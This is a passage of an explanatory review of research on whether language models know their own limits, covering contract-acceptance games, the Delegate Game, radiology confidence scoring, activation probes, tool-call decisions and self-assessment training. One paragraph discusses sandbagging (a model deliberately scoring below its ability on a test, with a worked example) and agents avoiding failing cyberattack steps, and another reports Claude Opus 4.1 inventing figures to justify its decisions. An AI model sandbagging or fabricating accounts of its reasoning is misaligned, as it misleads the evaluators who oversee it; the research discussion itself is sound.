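All the models stayed overconfident, and their average forecasts were still above 50% after eight offers. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell much further, to about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Greater general ability did not guarantee this improvement, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

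#### Why earning more is not the same as choosing better

The models that earned more had improved only slightly at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve at all. To see how its profit could rise, let a be the share of solvable problems a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the problems are solvable, its average profit per contract is

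½ × (a − b).

A hypothetical model forecasts a 90% chance of success on 60% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65. The table compares how it would do under two acceptance rules with random and perfect choice.

| Rule | Solvable accepted | Unsolvable accepted | All accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept above 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
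| Accept above 80% | 60% | 30% | 45% | $0.15 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 |

Moving from the 50% rule to the 80% rule raises profit even though the forecasts are the same. The model could already rank the problems to some extent, but this did not increase profit while it accepted every problem. This fits Barkan and colleagues' explanation that profits rose for the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

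Refusing more often is therefore not a sign of better self-knowledge. Deciding by coin toss would also bring the acceptance rate down to the ideal 50%, but it would earn no profit. Rising profit does show that a model can tell the two kinds of problem apart to some extent, because random refusals would not have raised profit in this design.

The experiment can't show whether that ability reflects knowledge of the model's own strengths. Every problem was one that either all the original models could solve or none could, so a model could have chosen perfectly with only a general sense of which problems are hard. Leaving out problems that only some models can solve probably made the choice easier than it would be in ordinary work. However, a model received no feedback on contracts it declined, so it could not find out that it had been too cautious.

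Knowing when to decline can also help a model do harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an AI agent that avoids steps it would fail is more dangerous. They also consider *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model targets a score of 50 on a 100-question test and estimates that it can solve 80 questions, but can solve only 40. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80, chosen at random, and tries the other 50, but gets only about 25 of those right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice.

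### Inferring caution from the decisions

For each contract, the model stated a probability and decided whether to accept, so the researchers could test whether the two were consistent. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to $8, and found the probability threshold in each group that best separated accepted from declined offers. In nearly all cases, models accepted offers when their stated probability was above the threshold and declined them when it was below.

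That level also reveals how a model weighs losses against gains. At the threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with no money accepts only when its chance of success is above 80%, the equation gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. For this model, losing a dollar lowers utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. With a threshold of 50%, u(−1) would be −1, and the model would be risk-neutral. Barkan and colleagues repeated the calculation for each amount of money and found that every model was risk-averse, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

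The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities. This explains how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accept far fewer contracts after lowering its forecasts only a little. If many forecasts lie just above the threshold, a small drop puts them below it.

The calculation assumes that a model's stated probabilities guide its decisions, but a model's stated probability might be 80% on problems where its decisions reflect a 50% chance. An 80% threshold would then result from inflated probabilities rather than a special aversion to losses. The instruction to decline doubtful contracts could also have raised the threshold. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions, but take the consistent thresholds as evidence that the reports are reliable. Consistency alone doesn't show this, because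 inflated probabilities would produce equally consistent thresholds as long as they ranked the problems in the same order.

Two features of the experiment also make consistency easier to achieve. The model wrote its probability and then its decision on the same line, so it could fit the decision to the number. And a model that accepts 95% of its offers will be at least 95% consistent with a threshold of zero, even if its decisions don't depend on its forecasts.

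### The Delegate Game

Animals can't say how sure they are, so psychologists let them skip trials and observe which ones they skip. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, September 2025) adapts this method to test 17 language models, including GPT-5 with reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the *Delegate Game*, a model and a simulated teammate together try to get as many questions right as possible. Ackerman first has the model answer every question in an ordinary test, to find out which ones it gets right. The game then opens with a record of 50 other questions, showing the model's answers and whether the teammate got each one right. For every new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, without having to state its confidence.

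If only the number of right answers matters, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than its teammate, so it has to judge both chances. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they used the teammate's record.

#### Separating confidence from difficulty

A model could play fairly well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. To allow for this, Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results after removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty. These included the subject, the question's length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models that output the probabilities they give to possible answers, Ackerman also removed the effect of each model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

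Across all 17 models and four sets of questions, the strongest such correlation was 0.3. If a model would get half the questions right and answers half of them itself, a simple correlation of 0.3 means that it answers 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. Few models showed a significant effect on all four sets.

Correctness is a strict standard for judging delegation, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman therefore also used *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Comparing entropy with delegation tests whether the model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty poorly predicts its errors. The highest correlation between the two was nearly 0.5, on multiple-choice questions.

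Both figures could understate the models' self-knowledge, because nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give in the game differed from their answers in the earlier test, which makes that test an imperfect record of what they could do in the game. The figures could also overstate it, because the controls may have missed some signs of difficulty. In a 2026 summary of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ackerman adds that models may have learned facts about their own strengths in training, in which case they would not need an internal signal of confidence. Comparing each model's decisions with other models' errors would be a stronger control, since earlier experiments found that models' forecasts matched other models' performance nearly as well as their own.

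Models also followed misleading clues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the visible features that predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. Together, the visible features often predicted whether a model delegated at least as well as its correctness or entropy did.

#### Differences between models

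Newer models tended to do better, but well-calibrated confidence did not always lead to good decisions. OpenAI's models almost always answered too often, GPT-5 most of all. Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the record showed that a teammate had answered every question correctly.

Delegation is only worthwhile if the team beats both the model and the teammate working alone. Suppose the model in the example above has a teammate who gets half of any set of questions right. The team gets 57.5%, while either alone gets 50%. If the teammate gets 80% right, the same decisions give the team 72.5%, and the model should have delegated everything. Of the 17 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on short factual questions.

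A model can invent the reasons it gives for delegating. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its decisions, it often cited its own score on the first 50 questions, which the game had not given it. In one reply it put this score at 22% and delegated, while in others it put the score at 64% and answered. It seems to have made up the figures either after deciding or as it decided.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary report on the same game with fewer models, also found that models differ in how readily they delegate. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The same tendencies appeared when there was no teammate and a model could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to be the cause.

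#### Facts and reasoning

Models' ability to judge which questions they can answer seems to depend partly on the question format. In the preliminary report, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by choosing which multiple-choice science questions to answer, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. This could have meant that models judge their reasoning better than their knowledge of facts, but the two sets also differed in format, so the researchers rewrote each in the other's format. Several models that had failed on the factual questions then succeeded on the multiple-choice versions, while success on the science questions became much rarer when they were short-answer.

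The format mattered partly because it changed how models used their confidence. On the short factual questions, GPT-4o answered too often, Claude 3 Haiku delegated too often, and DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones during the game. These errors can hide a model's ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. The plain correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results is less affected by these errors. It was significant for most models on all four sets and reached 0.32.

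Ackerman's larger study found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions, or between the two formats. It included no human players, so the suggestion that people would be better at judging their knowledge of facts remains untested. The result differs from Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that factual failures are easier to predict than reasoning failures, but their models gave ratings after answering, and the questions were different.

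### Handing over a diagnosis

Whether a model answers or hands over a case matters in radiology because a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient and a specialist is often available. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests AI models on difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of its benchmark in September 2025. This version measured accuracy, which improved quickly. That November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The cases were deliberately complex, so these figures do not apply to everyday scans.

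The second version also measures confidence, according to the university's profile of project leader Suvrankar Datta. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the July 2026 results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Participants give a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns ten points if it is correct and loses ten if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

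| Measure | What it rewards | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct diagnoses | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted score | Correct diagnoses given with confidence, with deductions for confident errors | Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, enough cases handled alone, and passing uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The radiologists scored 988.7 on the confidence-weighted measure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model, 758, so Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 230 points below the radiologists. Since Gemini was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, most of that gap must come from differences in how confident they were and when they declined to answer.

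A single score still combines how much a participant knows with how readily it declines to answer. A participant who diagnoses 76 cases correctly with full confidence and answers "I don't know" to the other 124 scores 760, as does one who answers every case with full confidence and gets 138 right and 62 wrong. The first makes no mistakes but leaves most cases to a specialist, while the second would misdiagnose nearly a third of the patients. A hospital would use these two systems very differently, which is a good reason to report handover separately.

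The scoring may also give participants little reason to use the middle of the confidence scale. If, at each confidence level, a correct answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, participants should claim full confidence when their chance of being correct is above one half and say "I don't know" when it is lower. A model that honestly reported moderate confidence would then score lower than one that exaggerated. A rule based on the Brier score would avoid this, because its expected penalty is lowest when a participant states the true probability.

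According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open models and models trained for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Such a model could raise its score by declining cases at random, without identifying which ones it would get wrong. If it answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 30% right, it scores −800. Declining a random half would bring its score to about −400, and declining all of them would bring it to zero. Random refusals brought no gain in Barkan and colleagues' experiment because half the problems were solvable, but they look like an improvement when a model fails most tasks.

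Muse Spark's lead on handover raises the same difficulty. The Decoder reports that Meta had nearly halved the model's rate of false answers, because the model now refuses more often. The handover measure counts how many cases a model handles alone, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. But we would also need Muse Spark's diagnoses for the cases it declined to know whether it declined the right ones. Barkan and colleagues had comparable information, as did Ackerman, because they tested their models separately on every question.

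The lab has announced that it plans to publish a full scientific paper, and until it appears the differences between the leading models are hard to judge. Anthropic has released newer Claude models since July. These results show that models act on their limits less well than radiologists do, but they do not establish The Decoder's broader conclusion that models lack any sense of their own limits.

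### Stated confidence and actual choices

Ackerman compared models' decisions in the game directly with their stated confidence, by asking them outside the game how confident they were that they would get each question right. In most cases, the decisions followed the models' entropy more closely than stated confidence did, and the visible signs of difficulty less closely. A model's decisions therefore seem to depend somewhat more on its own uncertainty, and less on how hard a question looks, than its stated confidence does.

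Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and the model could pass. Models relied more on their estimates of how hard a question is for people when deciding whether to pass than when deciding whether to delegate. Barkan and colleagues' contracts had nearly the same terms as this game, so some of the apparent self-knowledge in them may also be a general judgement of difficulty.

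In the contracts, models tended to accept the problems they had rated as more promising, but their overall confidence did not match how often they accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average forecast stayed above 50% while its acceptance rate fell to about half. Its decisions and profits suggest that it learned a good deal from its failures, although its forecasts alone would suggest that it learned little.

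Cacioli's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a model's choices can also be less informative than its confidence ratings. The model withdrew nearly all its correct answers on one test but gave useful confidence ratings on another. A model may refuse a task because it is unlikely to succeed, risks a penalty, was told to be careful or learned the habit in training, and the refusal alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

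Varying the penalty for failure would help show whether a model's overstated confidence affects its decisions. If a failed contract cost $3 instead of $1, a profit-maximising model should accept only contracts with more than a 75% chance of success. Researchers could then look at the contracts the model only just accepts. If about 50% of these succeed at the $1 penalty and 75% at the $3 penalty, the model's decisions are well calibrated, even if it states a 90% chance each time. If fewer succeed, its decisions are overconfident too. If more succeed, it is turning down profitable contracts.

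## What internal signals and training add

A model that attempts a task it will fail may lack information about its limits, or it may have the information and not use it. In the first case, the model has to acquire the information, for instance by training on a record of its own failures. In the second, other software could read the information and decide whether the model should attempt the task. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a model's words and choices, so they have looked at the numbers it computes internally.

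### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from these numbers.

To build a probe for correctness, researchers give the model many questions and record the activations at the last token of each one, before the answer begins. They then let the model answer and mark the results. The simplest probe needs only the average activations on the questions the model got right, μ₁, and on those it got wrong, μ₀. The direction from one to the other is w = μ₁ − μ₀. If m is the midpoint between the averages, a new question with activations h gets the score

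score = (h − m) · w / |w|.

Suppose the activations had just two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1), and a new question with activations (2.6, 5) scores 0.6. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

Researchers test the probe on questions it was not trained on, preferably about other subjects, because a probe can learn shortcuts. If most of the hard questions are about Olympic medals, a probe that only recognises medal questions will seem to detect failure.

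A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts failure, but the model may not use it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes picked the right option more often than the models did. Other probes predicted which option the models would choose, often with over 90% accuracy, so the activations held both the right answer and the wrong one a model was about to give. However, the probes had the advantage of learning from an answer key. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

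### Predicting success from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (September 2025) applied this simple kind of probe to six open models. They trained it on trivia questions, then used it without retraining on other subjects, including cities, simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and the GSM8K word problems. They also asked the models for advance forecasts. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of the stated forecast.

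| Model | Trivia | Simple sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83, 0.58 | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73, 0.52 | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.58 |

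The probe beat the stated forecasts for every model on trivia and for five of the six on simple sums, where Llama 3.3 70B's stated forecasts were better. The other five models' activations contained useful information that hardly appeared in their forecasts.

On word problems, the probe trained on trivia did little better than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning mathematically rely on different internal signals. But the same probe worked well on sums, so the difference can't simply be between facts and mathematics. It may instead be between answers that take one step and answers that take several. The models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the word problems right, which is low for models like these and suggests that they answered without writing out their working. A probe trained on word problems predicted success on other word problems reasonably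 well, so the activations do contain information about failure on such problems that the trivia probe doesn't detect.

#### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

The researchers also used each model's record of right and wrong answers to train an "assessor", a classifier whose only input is the text of a question. On new trivia questions, the assessors had an average AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than the probes' 0.78, so predicting failure on familiar kinds of question did not require access to the model's internals. On unfamiliar kinds, the probes did much better than the assessors, scoring 0.84 against 0.68 on cities and 0.83 against 0.44 on sums.

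Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect a real signal of the model's competence. But a probe could also be detecting how well known the subject of a question is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Einstein's and Darwin's had the highest scores, and most other models would get those right too. Testing whether one model's probe predicts another model's errors would show how much of the signal is specific to the model.

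Some models replied that they didn't know, even though the prompt asked for an answer. The questions they declined had lower probe scores than the ones they attempted and got wrong. This would be expected if models act on the signal when it is very low, but it is only a correlation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite earlier causal evidence from Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions in small Gemma models that affect whether the model refuses to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly claims that models' confidence affects what they do. Models may therefore use some of this information, though not enough to make good decisions.

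### Why need is easier to predict than utility

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues used probes to improve the poor tool choices they had observed. Their *latent need estimator*, a small neural network, uses the activations of the model's last layer to predict whether the model will fail without the tool. For most of the six open models, it predicted need more accurately than the model's own report, and the gains were largest for smaller models.

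The researchers then let the estimator decide when to call the tool. The table compares the resulting scores with those the models got when they decided for themselves. The figures in brackets are the percentage of tasks on which the tool was called.

| Model | Names, model chooses | Names, estimator chooses | GSM-Hard, model chooses | GSM-Hard, estimator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 (30) | 0.76 (72) | 0.65 (31) | 0.67 (27) |
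| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 (56) | 0.81 (70) | 0.61 (63) | 0.62 (34) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.82 (95) | 0.81 (68) | 0.59 (56) | 0.60 (38) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 (0) | 0.79 (73) | 0.51 (5) | 0.43 (43) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 (100) | 0.69 (89) | 0.02 (97) | 0.10 (86) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 (92) | 0.79 (89) | 0.56 (94) | 0.59 (29) |

Some of the gains come from more searching. GPT-OSS improved from 0.72 to 0.76 on the names while its searches more than doubled. Limiting the number of searches gives a fairer test. When Qwen3-30B-Instruct could search only 40% of the names, picking them at random should have given about 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.14, or 0.74. Searching the 40% of names with the highest estimated need gave 0.78.

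Mistral's result on GSM-Hard shows why predicting need is not enough. A perfect predictor of need could never lower the score, because it would call the calculator only on problems that Mistral gets wrong anyway. But the score fell from 0.52 without the calculator to 0.43 when the estimator decided when to use it. The estimator must therefore have called the calculator unnecessarily, on problems Mistral would have solved unaided, in at least 9% of all problems, or about a fifth of its calls. Mistral lost right answers this way because it used the calculator badly, whereas unnecessary calls to a tool it used well would have done little harm.

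Wu and colleagues also trained estimators of utility, which try to predict whether a call will improve the answer. These gave only small and inconsistent gains. Whether the model needs a call depends only on the model and the question, and the activations already reflect both before the answer begins. Utility also depends on the search results, which the activations can't reflect before the search has run. Describing the tool to the model did not reliably improve the predictions.

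Utility is also harder to learn because its labels are noisier. Each label is the difference between two scores, so chance variation in either run can change it. Both estimators might improve with more information, since Wu and colleagues used only the last layer and did not search for a better one.

### From 20 + 20 to products of twelve-digit numbers

In May 2026, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* made a stronger claim, that models have the information they need to decide whether to call a tool but fail to use it. The researchers built a benchmark of 18 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty, and used it to test four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

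One of the tasks offers the model a calculator:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Easy | 20 + 20 |
| Medium | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 |
| Hard | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 |

The multiplication in the hard example takes 11 × 12 = 132 single-digit multiplications by the schoolbook method. A model should do the easy calculation itself and use the calculator for the hard one. To label the tasks, the researchers made each model answer without tools and marked a tool as necessary if the model failed. They trained a probe on activations from all layers for 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

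By default, the models called tools often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of them without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls. The researchers describe this as overuse, too, but that is less convincing because the model failed most of the easy tasks without tools.

Telling the models to use tools sparingly also suppressed many of the calls they needed. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model recognised the need for a tool and wrote that it would call one, but never produced a valid call.

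#### Putting the signal to use

The researchers next used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed one, and the model continued from there. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gaining 5.2.

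For Qwen3-4B, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy at about 0.76 tool calls per task. A simpler signal, the probability the model gave to "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools, gave 87.1% at the same rate. The model's stated confidence was harder to use because so many of the values were tied. Much of the information in the probe was thus available by asking the model a question. The main fault in the model's ordinary behaviour was that its tool calls did not follow its own assessment.

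#### What else the probe could be reading

Counting digits would easily separate 20 + 20 from the hard example. Without tools, Qwen3-14B solved 78% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones. By a rough calculation, predicting success from difficulty level alone would give an AUROC of about 0.78. The probe's AUROC was much higher, at 0.96, and the probe also did well within each level.

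However, each level mixes very different tasks. The easy level includes both small sums and the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character string that a model can hardly work out without tools. A probe that recognises the type of task could do well within a level without detecting anything about the particular problem. But the researchers found that probes still worked on types of task left out of their training, as long as these belonged to the same broad category.

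They also trained a probe for Qwen3-4B to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones without using the model's own results. At similar numbers of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's failures. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not rule out a role for surface signs of difficulty. Without retraining, the original probe's success on the benchmark only partly carried over to six sets of ordinary search questions, where its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80.

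The phrase "already know" is therefore too strong. The model's activations contained the information needed for a good decision, but the probe had to learn how to combine that information from 900 examples of what the model could and could not do, a record the model itself did not have.

### Training the model to judge itself

Developers can also train the whole model to assess itself instead of attaching a probe. This can change the ability the model is meant to assess, because the same parameters produce both the assessment and the solution. If training damages the model's mathematical skill, "I can solve this" may no longer be true of problems the model could solve before. In the extreme case, a model that had lost all its skill and declined every problem would assess itself correctly every time.

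Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues measured both effects in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They trained six open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. To determine the right decision for each problem, they ran the original model on it five times. They counted "solve" as right if at least one of the five answers was correct in mathematics, or at least three in multiple-choice science, where guessing is easier.

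*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example outputs. In one version the examples contained only decisions, and in others they gave an explanation first. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the original model. After training, the researchers retested what each model could solve and scored its decisions against its new ability.

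The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising problems the model should solve and problems it should hand over. A model that makes the same decision every time scores at most 0.5. The table gives this score for mathematics and, in brackets, the share of its original problem-solving performance that the model kept.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on decisions | Fine-tuned with its own explanations | Reinforcement learning |
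|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 (10.5%) | 0.68 (91.9%) | 0.80 (98.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 (13.3%) | 0.65 (95.0%) | 0.80 (100.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 (89.2%) | 0.66 (98.8%) | 0.77 (101.4%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 (84.3%) | 0.67 (98.2%) | 0.75 (100.9%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 (2.1%) | 0.84 (96.6%) | 0.89 (101.9%) |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 (3.0%) | 0.78 (49.7%) | 0.89 (100.8%) |

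Fine-tuning on decisions alone nearly destroyed the mathematical skill of four of the models. Their self-assessment also got worse, probably because they had learned to describe abilities they no longer had. Reinforcement learning improved self-assessment and left their mathematical skill almost intact. Its advantage was smaller in science, where its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 and it was not the best method for every model.

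A probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged, but it was less accurate than reinforcement learning in a separate comparison on mathematics. The probe scored 0.70 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-4B, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85.

#### What the training taught

The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a harder set called MATH500 and the AIME competition, so a model could do well by recognising which set a problem came from. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the decisions within each set. Scores fell by only 3.4 to 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, so the models had learned something about individual problems, but recognising the source would account for most of their success.

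The skill transferred between subjects, but less well from mathematics to science. After training on science, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics. After training on mathematics, they scored 0.63 and 0.51 on science. On a new set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest.

On 722 Python problems, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.36 to 0.64. The model still chose to attempt 83% of the problems, though it solved only 58% in a single try. The lenient labels used for mathematics could encourage this optimism. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so the training would usually teach it to attempt the problem, even though most users want the first answer to be right.

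To test whether each model's decisions on the Python problems reflected knowledge of its own abilities, Yang and colleagues compared them with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate on each problem, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate. After controlling for the model's own success rate, their correlation with OLMoE's was 0.04 to 0.09. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but a single model is an imperfect measure of general difficulty, and an average over several would be a stronger control.

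A model's decisions about which problems to decline can be useful even when they are imperfect. When a much larger Qwen model took over the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B declined, the pair reached 80% accuracy, compared with 72% when it took over the same number of problems chosen at random.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

In September 2026, Yax and colleagues reported a study of what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and calculation. For each model, they trained a copy to predict the original's accuracy before the original answered. The copies could no longer answer questions themselves, but this did not matter because the originals were still available.

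They compared the forecasts with two properties of the original model. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its *output consistency* measures how concentrated its probability is on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. With four equally likely options, consistency is 0. If the model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Consistency is therefore a good guide to accuracy except when the model is firmly wrong.

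Before training, the models' stated forecasts correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04, while forecasts from a probe attached to the trained copies correlated at 0.73. On science and medicine, though, the forecasts followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The forecast never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even though the model reliably chose the same wrong option on many questions.

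The exception was calculation, where Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test problems differed from the training problems but lay between them in difficulty, so the model had seen how it did on very similar ones. When the researchers tested calculation-trained models on science or medicine questions, the forecasts went back to following consistency. Across all subjects, the closer a question was to the training data, the better the forecast followed accuracy.

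#### How far this limits the optimistic reading

The probes for tool use could owe much of their success to the same signal. A model asked for the product of two twelve-digit numbers without working has no firm answer, and a probe could detect that uncertainty. The hard knowledge tasks in the May study concern invented events and organisations, about which a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer consistently, so the benchmark contains few of the errors that Yax and colleagues warn about. In ordinary use, a model may give the same false date every time because it learned that date from its training text. A search would correct the date, but a signal based on consistency would not trigger one.

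Such errors are more common on some tasks than others. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. One model made nine errors and the other eight. For six of these 17 errors, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that consistent errors are not rare.

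Yax and colleagues studied factual questions that models answered without reasoning. On long mathematics problems, a model that makes mistakes may well make a different one on each attempt, so consistency across attempts could be a better guide there. Yang and colleagues recorded five attempts at each problem, so their data could test this. If their trained models hand over problems with five different wrong answers but keep those with the same wrong answer five times, consistency probably explains the transfer between subjects.

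Models thus appear to fail in both ways. Their internal signals often show uncertainty that their forecasts and tool calls do not reflect, and better use of those signals would prevent some failures. But the signals may not reveal an error when a model has learned the wrong answer as firmly as it would a right one. The calculation results show that training on very similar problems can catch such errors. An external rule based on tests, like the one Sato suggests for multiplication, can also catch them because it applies however sure the model is.

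### What remains possible through an API

Probes read a model's activations, and the training methods change its parameters, or *weights*. Researchers can do both with open models because they can download the weights. A company that offers a model only through an API typically returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. This is why Wu and colleagues could build need estimators for their six open models but not for GPT-5.5. Outsiders also can't check whether the leading commercial models contain the same signals.

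Users of API models can still ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has given. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the confidence stated along with answers had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with the three extra answers. These figures are very uncertain because the models made so few errors. Stated confidence also depended on the prompt's wording, and 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 changed when the researchers asked again about the same answers with equivalent prompts. Repeating the question costs more and misses consistent errors, but it can expose unstable ones. For programming tasks, users can also tell the model to look for bugs.

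The most promising substitute for a probe is a record of the model's past results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' assessors needed only the text of the questions and a list of which ones the model had got right. They matched the probes on new trivia questions but were useless on sums, so a user would have to collect results on the same kind of task. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly trains a separate language model on past results to predict whether a named model will answer correctly. Unlike the API model's own confidence, such a predictor can learn that the model is consistently wrong about something, if somebody has checked similar answers. The user would have to retest the predictor whenever the provider changes the model.
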